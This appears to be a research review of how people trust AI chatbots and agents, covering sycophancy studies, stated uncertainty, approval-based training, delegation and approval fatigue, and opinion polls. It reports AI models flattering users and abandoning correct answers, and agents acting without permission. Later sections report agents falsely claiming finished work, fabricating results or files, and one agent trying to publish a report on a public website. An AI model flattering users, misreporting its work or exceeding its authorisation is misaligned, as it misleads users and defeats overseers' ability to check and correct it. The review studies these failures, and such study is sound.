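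Half of each group saw the correct answer after each question. In the flattering AI's group, trust ratings fell significantly among people who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not among the others (p = 0.26). This only partly supports Carro's conclusion that trust fell whether or not people could check the AI's answers. Carro also excluded 70 participants (41%), some because the flattering AI had malfunctioned and given them accurate answers. Exclusions that affect only one group can make it differ from the other for reasons unrelated to flattery.

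Some people noticed the flattery without help. Sixteen participants used the flattering AI on every question and never saw a correct answer. Fifteen of them said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and twelve said this was because it tended to agree with them. They may have followed it anyway because doing so only meant keeping their own answers. Carro acknowledges that the flattery was highly exaggerated, so people may miss a subtler version.

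An experiment with 224 people suggests that compliments can make a chatbot's flattery easier to notice, so flattery may work best when the chatbot sounds matter-of-fact. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied whether a chatbot paid compliments and whether it changed its position to suit the user. Changing position made a complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust. The first story experiment by Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern, with flattery raising moral trust by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm and chatty.

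Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary AI with no instructions about agreement as a comparison, which Cheng and colleagues had not done. They asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary one, one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly flattering one and a strongly flattering one.

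In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mild flatterer 45% and the strong flatterer 9%. Yet people trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one, rating them 3.73 and 4.26 out of 5. Ratings of the two flattering versions did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary one.

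More flattery therefore earned no extra trust, perhaps because the ordinary model was already agreeable. On one test with two possible answers, it chose the one that matched the user's stated view 72% of the time, whereas a neutral model would do so about half the time. A loss of trust caused by criticism may likewise explain most of the higher trust that Cheng and colleagues found.

The 200 participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the model give up a correct answer, so they didn't knowingly prefer a less accurate AI. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, although it was instructed to stay respectful. Naveed and Fain point out that they can't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone. With about 50 people per version, they could also have missed moderate differences between the flattering versions and the ordinary one.

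Other users hardly noticed flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, novices rated a very flattering chatbot and a less flattering one as equally helpful and reliable, although flattering help can keep people from correcting their misconceptions. Twelve of them had seen other chatbots contradict themselves to agree, and three took an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning sign. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people noticed a chatbot's opinions moving towards their own but greatly underestimated the shift.

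| Study | What the AI agreed with | Compared with | Trust in the flattering AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | The user's side in a personal conflict | An AI that took the other side | Higher |
| Carro | The user's answers to factual questions | Standard ChatGPT | Lower |
| Sun | The user's position | A chatbot that kept its own position | Lower with compliments, higher with a neutral tone |
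| Naveed and Fain | The user's policy opinions | The ordinary model | No clear difference |
| *Invisible Saboteurs* | The user's ideas about a problem | A less flattering chatbot | No difference in perceived reliability |

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but two differences stand out. Trust fell when people could find out that the AI's agreement had led them to a wrong answer, or when compliments made the agreement obvious. It rose when users could not check the answer independently and the alternative was an AI that took the other side. If this applies to agents, one that agrees with a traveller's mistaken belief about a visa rule may lose their trust when they reach the border, while flattery about their taste in hotels may never be exposed.

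### Telling users about the flattery

A warning might help users who haven't considered that an AI could be flattering them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to the same kind of flattering GPT-4o about their own conflicts. Some saw no label. Others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second said that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third added that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

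The plain AI label made no detectable difference. The label about agreement lowered moral trust by 0.18 of a standard deviation and performance trust by 0.11, and the longest label had similar effects. All the participants talked to the same model, so these differences came from the labels. The drop in moral trust was smaller than the gain of about 0.3 that the flattering AI had over the critical one in Cheng and colleagues' study.

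None of the labels reliably changed people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to repair the relationship. The results don't rule out a small benefit on the first measure, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. The labels also didn't affect how much people felt the chatbot understood and cared for them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work partly through these feelings, which a warning doesn't change. If so, a user could rate an AI as less honest and still be persuaded by it.

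### Admitted uncertainty

An honest system also has to convey how sure it is. If an agent is very unsure whether a stopover requires a visa but answers as if certain, it misleads the traveller about its confidence, even if the answer is right.

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns each option a probability that users don't normally see. Steyvers and colleagues used these probabilities as a measure of the model's confidence. For short written answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". They then showed people the answers with the model's explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct.

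In the first of two main experiments, 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations. They generally overestimated the AI's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they had more confidence in the right one only 59–60% of the time, whereas the models' own confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. In a UC Irvine summary (2025), Steyvers described a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

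In the second experiment, 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or similar words. These statements came alone, with a short explanation or with a long one. People were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty, as they should be if the wording is honest.

People's confidence also rose with the length of the explanation. Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, made people more confident than short ones of 24 to 34 words, which in turn made them more confident than a bare statement of about nine words. The extra words didn't help people recognise right answers. People favoured the right answer of a pair 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance.

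Steyvers and colleagues also estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's real confidence. Participants had seen the three levels of wording regardless of how confident the model was, so the researchers kept only the judgements where the two happened to match. For example, they kept judgements of a low-confidence answer only if it began with something like "I am not sure". In these judgements, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

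Nobody in the experiment used an AI whose wording was always honest. People who did might learn to take its doubts seriously, or might tire of them and switch to a more confident rival. The matched wording helped participants judge when to doubt the AI, but they still didn't know what to answer instead, so they didn't get more of the multiple-choice questions right. An agent's user can act on a doubt by asking someone else or delaying a booking. The gaps may also be larger or smaller for current models.

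Steyvers and colleagues found that people were less confident in an AI's answers when it admitted doubt. An AI can avoid this drop in confidence by always sounding sure. The study didn't ask whether admitting doubt made the AI seem more honest.

### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. If raters can't tell an honest answer from one that only seems honest, training rewards both equally. It may reward the dishonest answer more if that answer is more pleasant or sounds more certain.

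Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that users value honesty when asked about it but reward agreement when they judge a particular answer. Raters who lack expertise tend to use fluency, confidence and length as signs of quality, so training can reward a legal or medical answer for sounding right. The paper, which argues against training AI on people's combined preferences, presents no new data.

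Several of the experiments above support parts of this claim. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering responses 9–15% higher in quality than critical ones and were more willing to use the flattering AI again. Longer responses made Steyvers and colleagues' participants more confident without improving their judgement. Naveed and Fain also cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people sometimes preferred answers that agreed with the user, even when these were no more truthful.

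Other evidence suggests that developers' incentive to make models flatter users has limits. Naveed and Fain's strongly flattering version earned no more approval than the ordinary model. Carro's participants often stopped using an AI that agreed with their wrong answers. Flattery that earns high individual ratings can also provoke public criticism. Cheng and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after a backlash over its excessive sycophancy.

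These limits may stop developers from making models absurdly flattering without leading them to make models honest. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the ordinary model already agreed with users too often. Making it agree more did not raise approval, and making it put accuracy first lowered approval. A developer who followed those ratings would have kept the ordinary version. However, if users disliked the accuracy-first version mainly for its tone, the developer could make it friendlier and keep it honest without losing approval. Experiments that vary tone and agreement separately, on questions with known answers, could show whether tone was the main reason.

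Developers can also train for honesty directly. Kazeev and Phan propose checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities across different phrasings of the same question. This resembles Steyvers and colleagues' comparison, and it doesn't depend on whether users like the answer. Kazeev and Phan warn that training on results instead of approval would create a different incentive to mislead. If patients are more likely to take a medicine when they overestimate its benefits, a model rewarded for patients' recovery could learn to exaggerate them. They therefore argue that honesty should be a fixed limit on what a model may say, which no gain in approval or results can override.

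## Studies of agents that act for their users

A chatbot that recommends a hotel leaves the decision to the user, but an agent that books one may already have spent the user's money by the time it reports back. The user then has to judge whether the booking is right, whether the agent was allowed to make it, and whether its report is true. Experiments on advice deal mostly with the first of these questions, whether the choice is right.

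An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. It might find the ideal room but charge it to the traveller's work card, then describe everything accurately. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, such an agent shows ability but arguably lacks integrity. Researchers can score whether an agent was entitled to act as it did separately from whether it succeeded. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) counted how often agents reached a goal without committing any violation. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, did so in 50% of runs on tasks that tested its conduct. The paper calls conduct without violations "trust", but it didn't measure users' opinions. Its main subject is a different agent, Fo, which scored 85%, so the tasks may have suited Fo better.

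### An email that nobody had read

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied users' opinions of OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They asked 20 computer science undergraduates to complete five tasks with it. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. After each task, the students answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows their average ratings.

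| Rating | Find a fee deadline | Email a professor | Compare internships | Plan two days | Check an assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.80 | 3.70 | 4.70 | 4.30 | 4.80 |
| Trust | 3.90 | 3.10 | 3.95 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| Supervision required | 2.05 | 2.60 | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.35 |
| Usefulness | 4.30 | 3.45 | 4.35 | 4.05 | 4.25 |
| Knew what it would do | 4.00 | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.75 | 3.70 |
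| Should ask before acting | 2.85 | 4.65 | 2.50 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| Want to check the result | 3.45 | 3.80 | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.35 |

In the email task, OpenClaw wrote the message and sent it without showing it to the student first. Students trusted the agent significantly less in this task than in three of the other four, and wanted it to ask first significantly more than in any other task. Their ratings of how much supervision it needed did not differ significantly between tasks. Students may have wanted to approve the email without supervising the rest of the work, although a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate difference in the supervision ratings.

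Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without permission even though the result was good. All 20 students mentioned the missing confirmation when asked what was most confusing or risky about the email task. In the planning task, eight were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder. One complained that it had created the file and "failed to mention" it, a complaint about candour as well as permission.

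The email is a less clear case of unauthorised action than this suggests, because the task was to draft *and send* a message. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send it, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text. The students had authorised an email but not its wording, so the agent's mistake was similar to that of Baier's babysitter, who painted the nursery purple.

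It's also unclear whether the students regretted delegating a task that had turned out well. The email task had the lowest success rating of the five, so some of the lost trust may have come from doubts about the email itself. The student who wanted a review said this was because the message might have needed different content. The researchers didn't ask the students whether they regretted delegating. They inferred regret from written comments, and the question about confusing or risky aspects invited criticism.

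Pochampally and colleagues argue that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, not simply when the stakes are high. They point to the assignment check, which had the highest stakes but received ordinary ratings. However, OpenClaw only identified the right file and never submitted it, so the student still controlled the risky step. The comparison shows that people treat advice about an important matter differently from an action, but it can't show which feature of the action worried them because, as the researchers acknowledge, the two tasks differ in several ways.

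Each rating came from only one question, and none of the seven questions was about honesty. Every student did the tasks in the same order, so the email was also the first time they saw the agent contact someone. The documents were synthetic and the message went to a test account. Real consequences might strengthen the reaction, and people with less technical experience might react differently.

### Plans that look right

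Showing users what an agent intends to do only helps if they can spot a bad plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old. For each of six tasks, the agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution.

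Some participants could edit the plans, some could approve or correct each action, and some could do both. The table shows the results for the 63 who could do neither. Its trust figures come from the published calibration scores, since the researchers counted people as calibrated if they trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other plan.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Outcome correct |
|---|---|---|---|
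| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

The 63 participants in a study by He and colleagues barely distinguished sound plans from flawed ones, trusting an average of 87% of the sound plans and 86% of the flawed ones. The researchers conclude that trust was calibrated for high-quality plans but not for low-quality ones. Across all groups, calibration scores were 0.75 to 0.97 for the sound plans and 0.03 to 0.27 for the flawed ones. But someone who trusted every plan would score 1 on the sound plans and 0 on the flawed ones, so the high scores on sound plans reflect how readily participants trusted plans rather than how well they judged them.

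The plans may have been persuasive because they were neatly organised and covered most of what the user had asked for. In the currency task, for example, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. Someone who didn't know about this limit could read the plan carefully and find nothing wrong.

The researchers rated plans on their content and format, but asked participants about the outcome. The flawed plan for the credit card bill usually worked, so most people who trusted it were right about the outcome even though the study counted them as miscalibrated. The sound plan for Japan almost always failed, because the agent chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Trust didn't follow the outcomes either. Participants trusted the currency plan, which never worked, more than the flight plan, which nearly always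 did.

People judged somewhat better after they had seen the agent work. In the currency task, 89% of participants trusted the plan, but only 52% trusted the execution. Even so, about half accepted a result that was always wrong, and about 60% trusted a wrong itinerary for Japan.

Giving users more control didn't improve their calibration. People who could edit plans made the currency plan slightly better, but on average they worsened all three plans that were already sound. In the alarm task, correct outcomes fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions. Control over individual actions took more effort and helped most with the Japan trip, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. The students who used OpenClaw asked for previews before actions. This experiment suggests that previews would let them refuse actions but wouldn't ensure that they refused the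 right ones.

### What people choose to delegate

How much people want to delegate to an AI depends on the task, at least in imagined scenarios. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 scenarios about everyday life and work and showed nine to each of 289 American adults. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). Travel scored highest (2.40), and mental health and emotional support scored lowest (1.51).

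Participants trusted an AI agent less (3.02 out of 5) than a human worker (3.41) or a team of both (3.43). After adjustment for other factors, each extra point of trust in the agent was associated with about half a point more preference for automation, and concern about privacy made no detectable difference. But trust and preference were both measured by hypothetical questions in one survey, and stated trust predicts actual reliance much less well than it predicts stated preference.

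When describing how they would want the AI to work, some participants asked for a final say, such as approving an appointment before the AI confirmed it, and one wanted a subscription agent to "show proof" that it had cancelled the service. Only 9% of responses explicitly mentioned review, approval or similar control, and 3% mentioned evidence, reasons or proof. People who strongly agree that an agent should ask first may not think of this until a researcher raises it or the agent sends something.

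In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) recorded what 73 students did when given 16 small jobs in a system for managing a website, such as viewing posts, editing profiles and deleting users. Fifty of the students had an AI assistant that could do the jobs for them. The researchers found no significant link between the kind of job and how often students delegated it, so students didn't systematically keep deletions for themselves. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant.

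Students may have treated deleting a user like any other job because the user was invented and the deletion harmed nobody. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in developers' ordinary work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they asked 203 developers who use coding agents how independently they let the agents work on 11 activities, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities explained only 2%.

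These results seem to contradict Pochampally and colleagues' conclusion that trust depends on the task rather than the agent, but both could be true if people differ in which tasks they trust an agent to do. The remaining 70% of the variation in the developers' answers includes these individual differences, as well as measurement error. One developer might let an agent write tests but not documentation, while another does the opposite, and these differences would cancel out in the average for each activity. The OpenClaw students also agreed only modestly on which tasks deserved more trust, scoring 0.20 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. They scored 0.44 for wanting the agent to ask first.

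The evidence a user needs about an agent depends on how they delegate the work, even when the task is the same. Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, give the example of a patch, a small change that repairs a program. A developer who reads the patch before accepting it mainly needs to know whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent installs the same patch without review, the developer also needs to know how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone would notice it, and whether the agent will behave consistently next time. The paper offers a framework and no data, but it identifies a problem with simply asking developers whether they trust an agent. Two developers could give different answers about the same agent because one checks its patches and the other doesn't.

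Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Developers asked for more reliable work in 66% of the 175 usable answers. They asked to see what the agent was doing and why in 35%, for limits on what it could do in 34%, and for a way to contain or undo its mistakes in 19%. A trust score based only on performance would leave out much of what these developers wanted.

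### What approval records show

Developers can see how often users let an agent proceed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files, unless users changed its settings. In early 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of how users' choices about oversight change with experience. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users.

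The simplest explanation is that experienced users came to trust the agent by using it. Someone who has watched it run hundreds of harmless commands has good evidence that the next one will probably be harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text republished by The Greek Courier, suggests a "steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may have changed the settings to suit preferences they already had. People who dislike an agent are also unlikely to use it 750 times, so the experienced group could be more trusting than the new one even if nobody's opinion changed.

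Users may also have found a better way to supervise, watching the work and stopping it when something looks wrong instead of approving every step. That would explain why interruptions rose along with automatic approval. But interruptions could have risen only because users who no longer approve each step can't object by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt. To show that monitoring had improved, researchers would need to know whether users interrupted the right actions.

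Fatigue is a third possibility. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic thinks that many users approve requests by reflex. The 97% approval rate doesn't prove this, since careful reviewers would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe. The higher rejection rate for plans shows that users do sometimes object, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

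Anthropic ran an experiment that provides better evidence. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 14% of the testers refused it. If they approved harmless requests 97% of the time, as ordinary users do with requests in general, their sensitivity ($d'$) was about 0.8, which is poor for commands that were supposed to be obviously dangerous.

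The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with fatigue, although testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also used these results to justify its own product change, which replaced most permission requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

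Wu and colleagues found signs that developers don't match their approvals to the risks. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, not significantly different from the 67% among other developers. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who reported none (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers reported their own habits, and quickly approving a familiar command can be sensible.

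Long-term records of code review are just as ambiguous. The essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a study of more than 11,000 reviews of agents' code. With longer use, approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points and comments fell by 22%. Reviewers may have stopped paying attention, or they may have learned which jobs to give the agent and so received better code. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by planting known errors at different stages and counting how many the reviewers caught.

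Approval records are becoming harder to interpret as defaults change. From August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans began with the automated check switched on. Before then, users had to choose to let the agent proceed without asking, so researchers could learn something about them from that choice. Users who leave the new setting on may trust the agent, trust the check, or never have thought about either.

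### False reports of finished work

When an agent wrongly says it has finished a job, the user lacks both the finished work and the information needed to repair it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to be finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

In tests where researchers could see everything the agents did, agents often misreported their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with a set of files to read. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one required file unopened. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or missing files. The agents often guessed,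 made up results or switched to another source without saying so, and several models created a fake file.

Rates are lower in records of real work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe cases of "overselling success" in 1.8% of sessions in a public collection. The tests deliberately included obstacles or demanding checks, whereas the 1.8% counts only severe cases and is based on sessions that include ones where everything went well. That rate is still high enough for regular users to notice. A developer who ran 100 sessions in a month would have about an 84% chance of at least one severe case ($1 - 0.982^{100} \approx 0.84$).

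A task's difficulty may not reliably show whether an agent's report needs checking. Advani found that agents falsely claimed success at higher rates on easier tasks, because they declared the work finished after little exploration. Language models that judged the agents' work also tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of completion. Another AI asked to check a report may therefore also accept a false claim, unless it inspects the files or database as well as the wording.

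A false report shows that an agent wasn't dependable on that occasion, but it isn't always a lie. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* provides stronger evidence of dishonesty than a simple comparison with the facts, because some of the reports contradicted the agent's own working record, which showed the files it had opened. Even so, a model can fail to use information available to it. *Why do models task game* investigates whether AI systems that only appear to complete tasks intend to mislead, follow a crude rule or misunderstand what the user wants.

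OpenAI published a system card, or safety document, with GPT-5.6, a predecessor of its current models. Its examples of bad behaviour included making up research results, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports. OpenAI blamed "overeagerness to complete the task" and a tendency to interpret instructions too permissively. If OpenAI is right, the same cause can produce both unauthorised actions and false reports. An agent that puts finishing first might use a forbidden method when the permitted one fails, or claim success when no method works. Anthropic describes an unauthorised action from its own offices, where Claude tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed, and an automated check stopped it.

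OpenAI's system card advises users to supervise GPT-5.6's coding work, particularly on long tasks. Transformer objects that many users don't know enough programming to do this. Supervision is also hard for experts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and only 20% kept or audited records of what agents did. Without such records, developers would have little to check an agent's report against if its mistakes didn't show up in the code.

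### Whether users change their ratings afterwards

None of these studies measured how users rate an agent's honesty and dependability after they discover such a false report. The students in the OpenClaw study rated the agent after every task, but their main complaint was about an email it had actually sent. He and colleagues asked participants about their trust after they had finished all six tasks, and the average ratings were around 3.5 out of 5. By then many participants had accepted wrong results, so their ratings can't show how they would have reacted to learning that the results were wrong.

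Wu and colleagues found that developers who met plausible but incorrect output more often were somewhat less likely to think agents were worth their cost (a correlation of −0.26). Bad experiences may lower developers' opinions of agents, or developers with low opinions may notice or remember more failures. The finding also concerns value for money rather than honesty.

Mittal and colleagues came closest to measuring how failures affect trust, though they measured willingness to delegate instead. They described five types of failure to each participant and asked how likely the person would be to delegate similar tasks after experiencing each one. Participants who had experienced a failure could describe what happened and answer about their own case.

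An experiment could measure perceived honesty and dependability separately by giving three groups the same agent with the same failed flight booking. The agent would admit the failure to the first group. It would tell the second group that the booking had succeeded because the airline's site had wrongly confirmed it, and tell the third group the same thing although its own record showed the failure. Participants would then learn what had happened and rate two statements: "The agent does what I ask" and "If the agent failed, it would tell me". If people separate honesty from dependability, the second rating should be lowest in the third group, while the first should be about the same in all three. Researchers could then give participants another trip to book and count how many delegated it to the agent and how many checked the result.

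## Population surveys and measured error rates

Most studies of agents involve students, software developers or paid online participants, whose opinions may not be typical. Pollsters can estimate how common an opinion is by questioning a cross-section of a country's adults. But they usually have room for only a few questions about trust, and the results depend heavily on the wording. Few respondents have agents in mind when asked about AI. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, asked 5,119 US adults what kind of AI first came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned agents.

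### How the question affects the answer

Pew's survey report *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use AI chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Pew also asked how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". 8% had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had little or none.

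Other pollsters ask about AI itself. Laughlin (2026) asked "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?" for *The AI Trust Report*, published by the polling company Morning Consult. YouGov (2026) also measured general trust in AI, in a poll with The Economist. In another poll, YouGov asked how much people trusted AI to do particular things, such as "provide accurate information". The table shows the results, all from the United States.

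| What people rated | Pollster and date | Trust or confidence | Little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI to "provide accurate information" | YouGov, April 2026 | 47% | 45% |
| AI in general | Morning Consult, May 2026 | 37% | 63% |
| AI in general | YouGov, February 2026 | 35% | 58% |
| AI to "make unbiased decisions" | YouGov, April 2026 | 32% | 56% |
| AI to "make ethical decisions" | YouGov, April 2026 | 23% | 64% |
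| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 8% (plus 25% "some") | 59% |

A journalist could therefore cite a reputable poll to report either that about half of Americans trust AI or that fewer than one in ten do.

Pollsters also have to decide which answers count as distrust. Laughlin concludes that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, but that figure includes the 27% who said they trust it "a little". The same answers show that 64% trust AI at least a little. Even surveys with similar answer options can get different results. In Morning Consult's survey, 15% said they trusted AI a lot, compared with 5% in a December 2025 survey by YouGov.

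The largest of these studies, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It was a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. According to The New Times (2025), 66% of respondents used AI regularly, but only 46% were "willing to trust" AI systems. Willingness to trust is close to trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, but it isn't an opinion about AI's qualities. The 46% figure could rise because people had more to gain from AI, even if they thought it no more truthful.

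### Accuracy and good intentions

Of these American polls, only YouGov's April survey asked people to rate both AI's accuracy and its ethics. Since 47% trusted AI to be accurate and 23% trusted it to make ethical decisions, at least 24% must have trusted its accuracy but not its ethics. This fits the evidence from questionnaires that people distinguish performance trust from moral trust.

In the same poll, 58% said that AI was worse than professionals at "making complex ethical decisions", and only 10% said it was better. However, the 58% may doubt AI's ability to make such decisions rather than its intentions, and might still believe that it is honest.

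Survey questions about candour usually concern companies. In Morning Consult's survey, 13% agreed that US AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. Only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement about the leaders.

People can also trust a product more than its maker. Morning Consult asks whether people trust a brand "to do the right thing" and subtracts the share who distrust it from the share who trust it. In the United States, ChatGPT scored 18 and its maker, OpenAI, scored 9. Part of the difference may come from people who know the chatbot but not the company, since 44% had no opinion of OpenAI.

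Pew asked only people who didn't use chatbots about the accuracy of chatbots. Of these non-users, 45% said that not trusting chatbots "to give accurate information" was a major reason they didn't use them, and another 30% called it a minor one. Pew asked users different questions, such as whether chatbots made them better informed (58% said yes), so the survey doesn't measure how many users trust the answers they get.

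None of these questions covers whether an AI system would lie, admit that it doesn't know something or report its own actions truthfully. The most relevant result for agents is from YouGov's December survey, in which 68% said they wouldn't let AI act without specific approval. The students who used OpenClaw wanted much the same, but developers' approval habits suggest that people who insist on approving actions may not check them closely first.

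### What people do with health information

Many people use chatbots for questions where a mistake could harm them. In Pew's survey, 42% of chatbot users said they used them to get medical advice. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked people what they did with health information from different sources. They recruited 300 people online from several countries in May 2024 and analysed the answers of 297. Of those, 23% lived in the United States. Only 63 of the 297 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

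| Source | People who used it | Median trust rating (1–5) | Cross-checked the information | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 4 | 49% | 63% |
| Health websites | 203 | 4 | 31% | 65% |
| Social media | 119 | 4 | 36% | 50% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 4 | 19% | 48% |

People gave all four sources the same median rating for trustworthiness, but they checked information from search engines more than twice as often as information from chatbots.

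People followed chatbots' advice less often, which Yun and Bickmore describe as more cautious use. They also checked the advice less, though cautious people would be expected to check it more. Of the 63 chatbot users, 30 followed the advice and 12 cross-checked it, so at least 18 followed it without reporting any checks. Some of this may have been harmless, since people asked chatbots about diet and fitness relatively often, and a suggested stretching routine may not need checking.

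The estimate is based on only 63 users, so the true share who cross-check could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 30%. The participants were people who take online surveys for money, describing chatbots that are now more than two years old. Across all sources, people with more positive attitudes to AI cross-checked slightly less (correlation −0.13).

The 47-country study suggests that unchecked reliance is also common at work. The New Times reports that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and that 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. These percentages don't show how often anyone skips a check or how serious the mistakes are, and they can't include mistakes that people never noticed.

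### Trust in news summaries and the errors in them

Two linked studies from 2025 allow a rough comparison of the public's trust in AI with its performance on the same kind of task. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each assistant 30 questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", in 14 languages. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

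They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as citing an article that didn't support the claim, were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters had added.

For the companion study, BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), the research company Ipsos surveyed 2,000 people in the UK in May 2025. Just over a third said they trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information. Among those under 35, half did. The foreword to the test of the assistants makes the much stronger claim that these people "completely trust" AI to do so, and calls their confidence misplaced.

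The relevant comparison for this trust is the 20% of answers with significant accuracy problems, not the 45% with problems of any kind. But this comparison can't show whether people trust AI too much. Even if everyone in the UK correctly believed that about four in five summaries were free of serious errors, only a third might call that trustworthy.

The error rate also depends on what people ask. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Someone who mostly asks about football could reasonably trust an assistant more than someone who asks about tariffs does.

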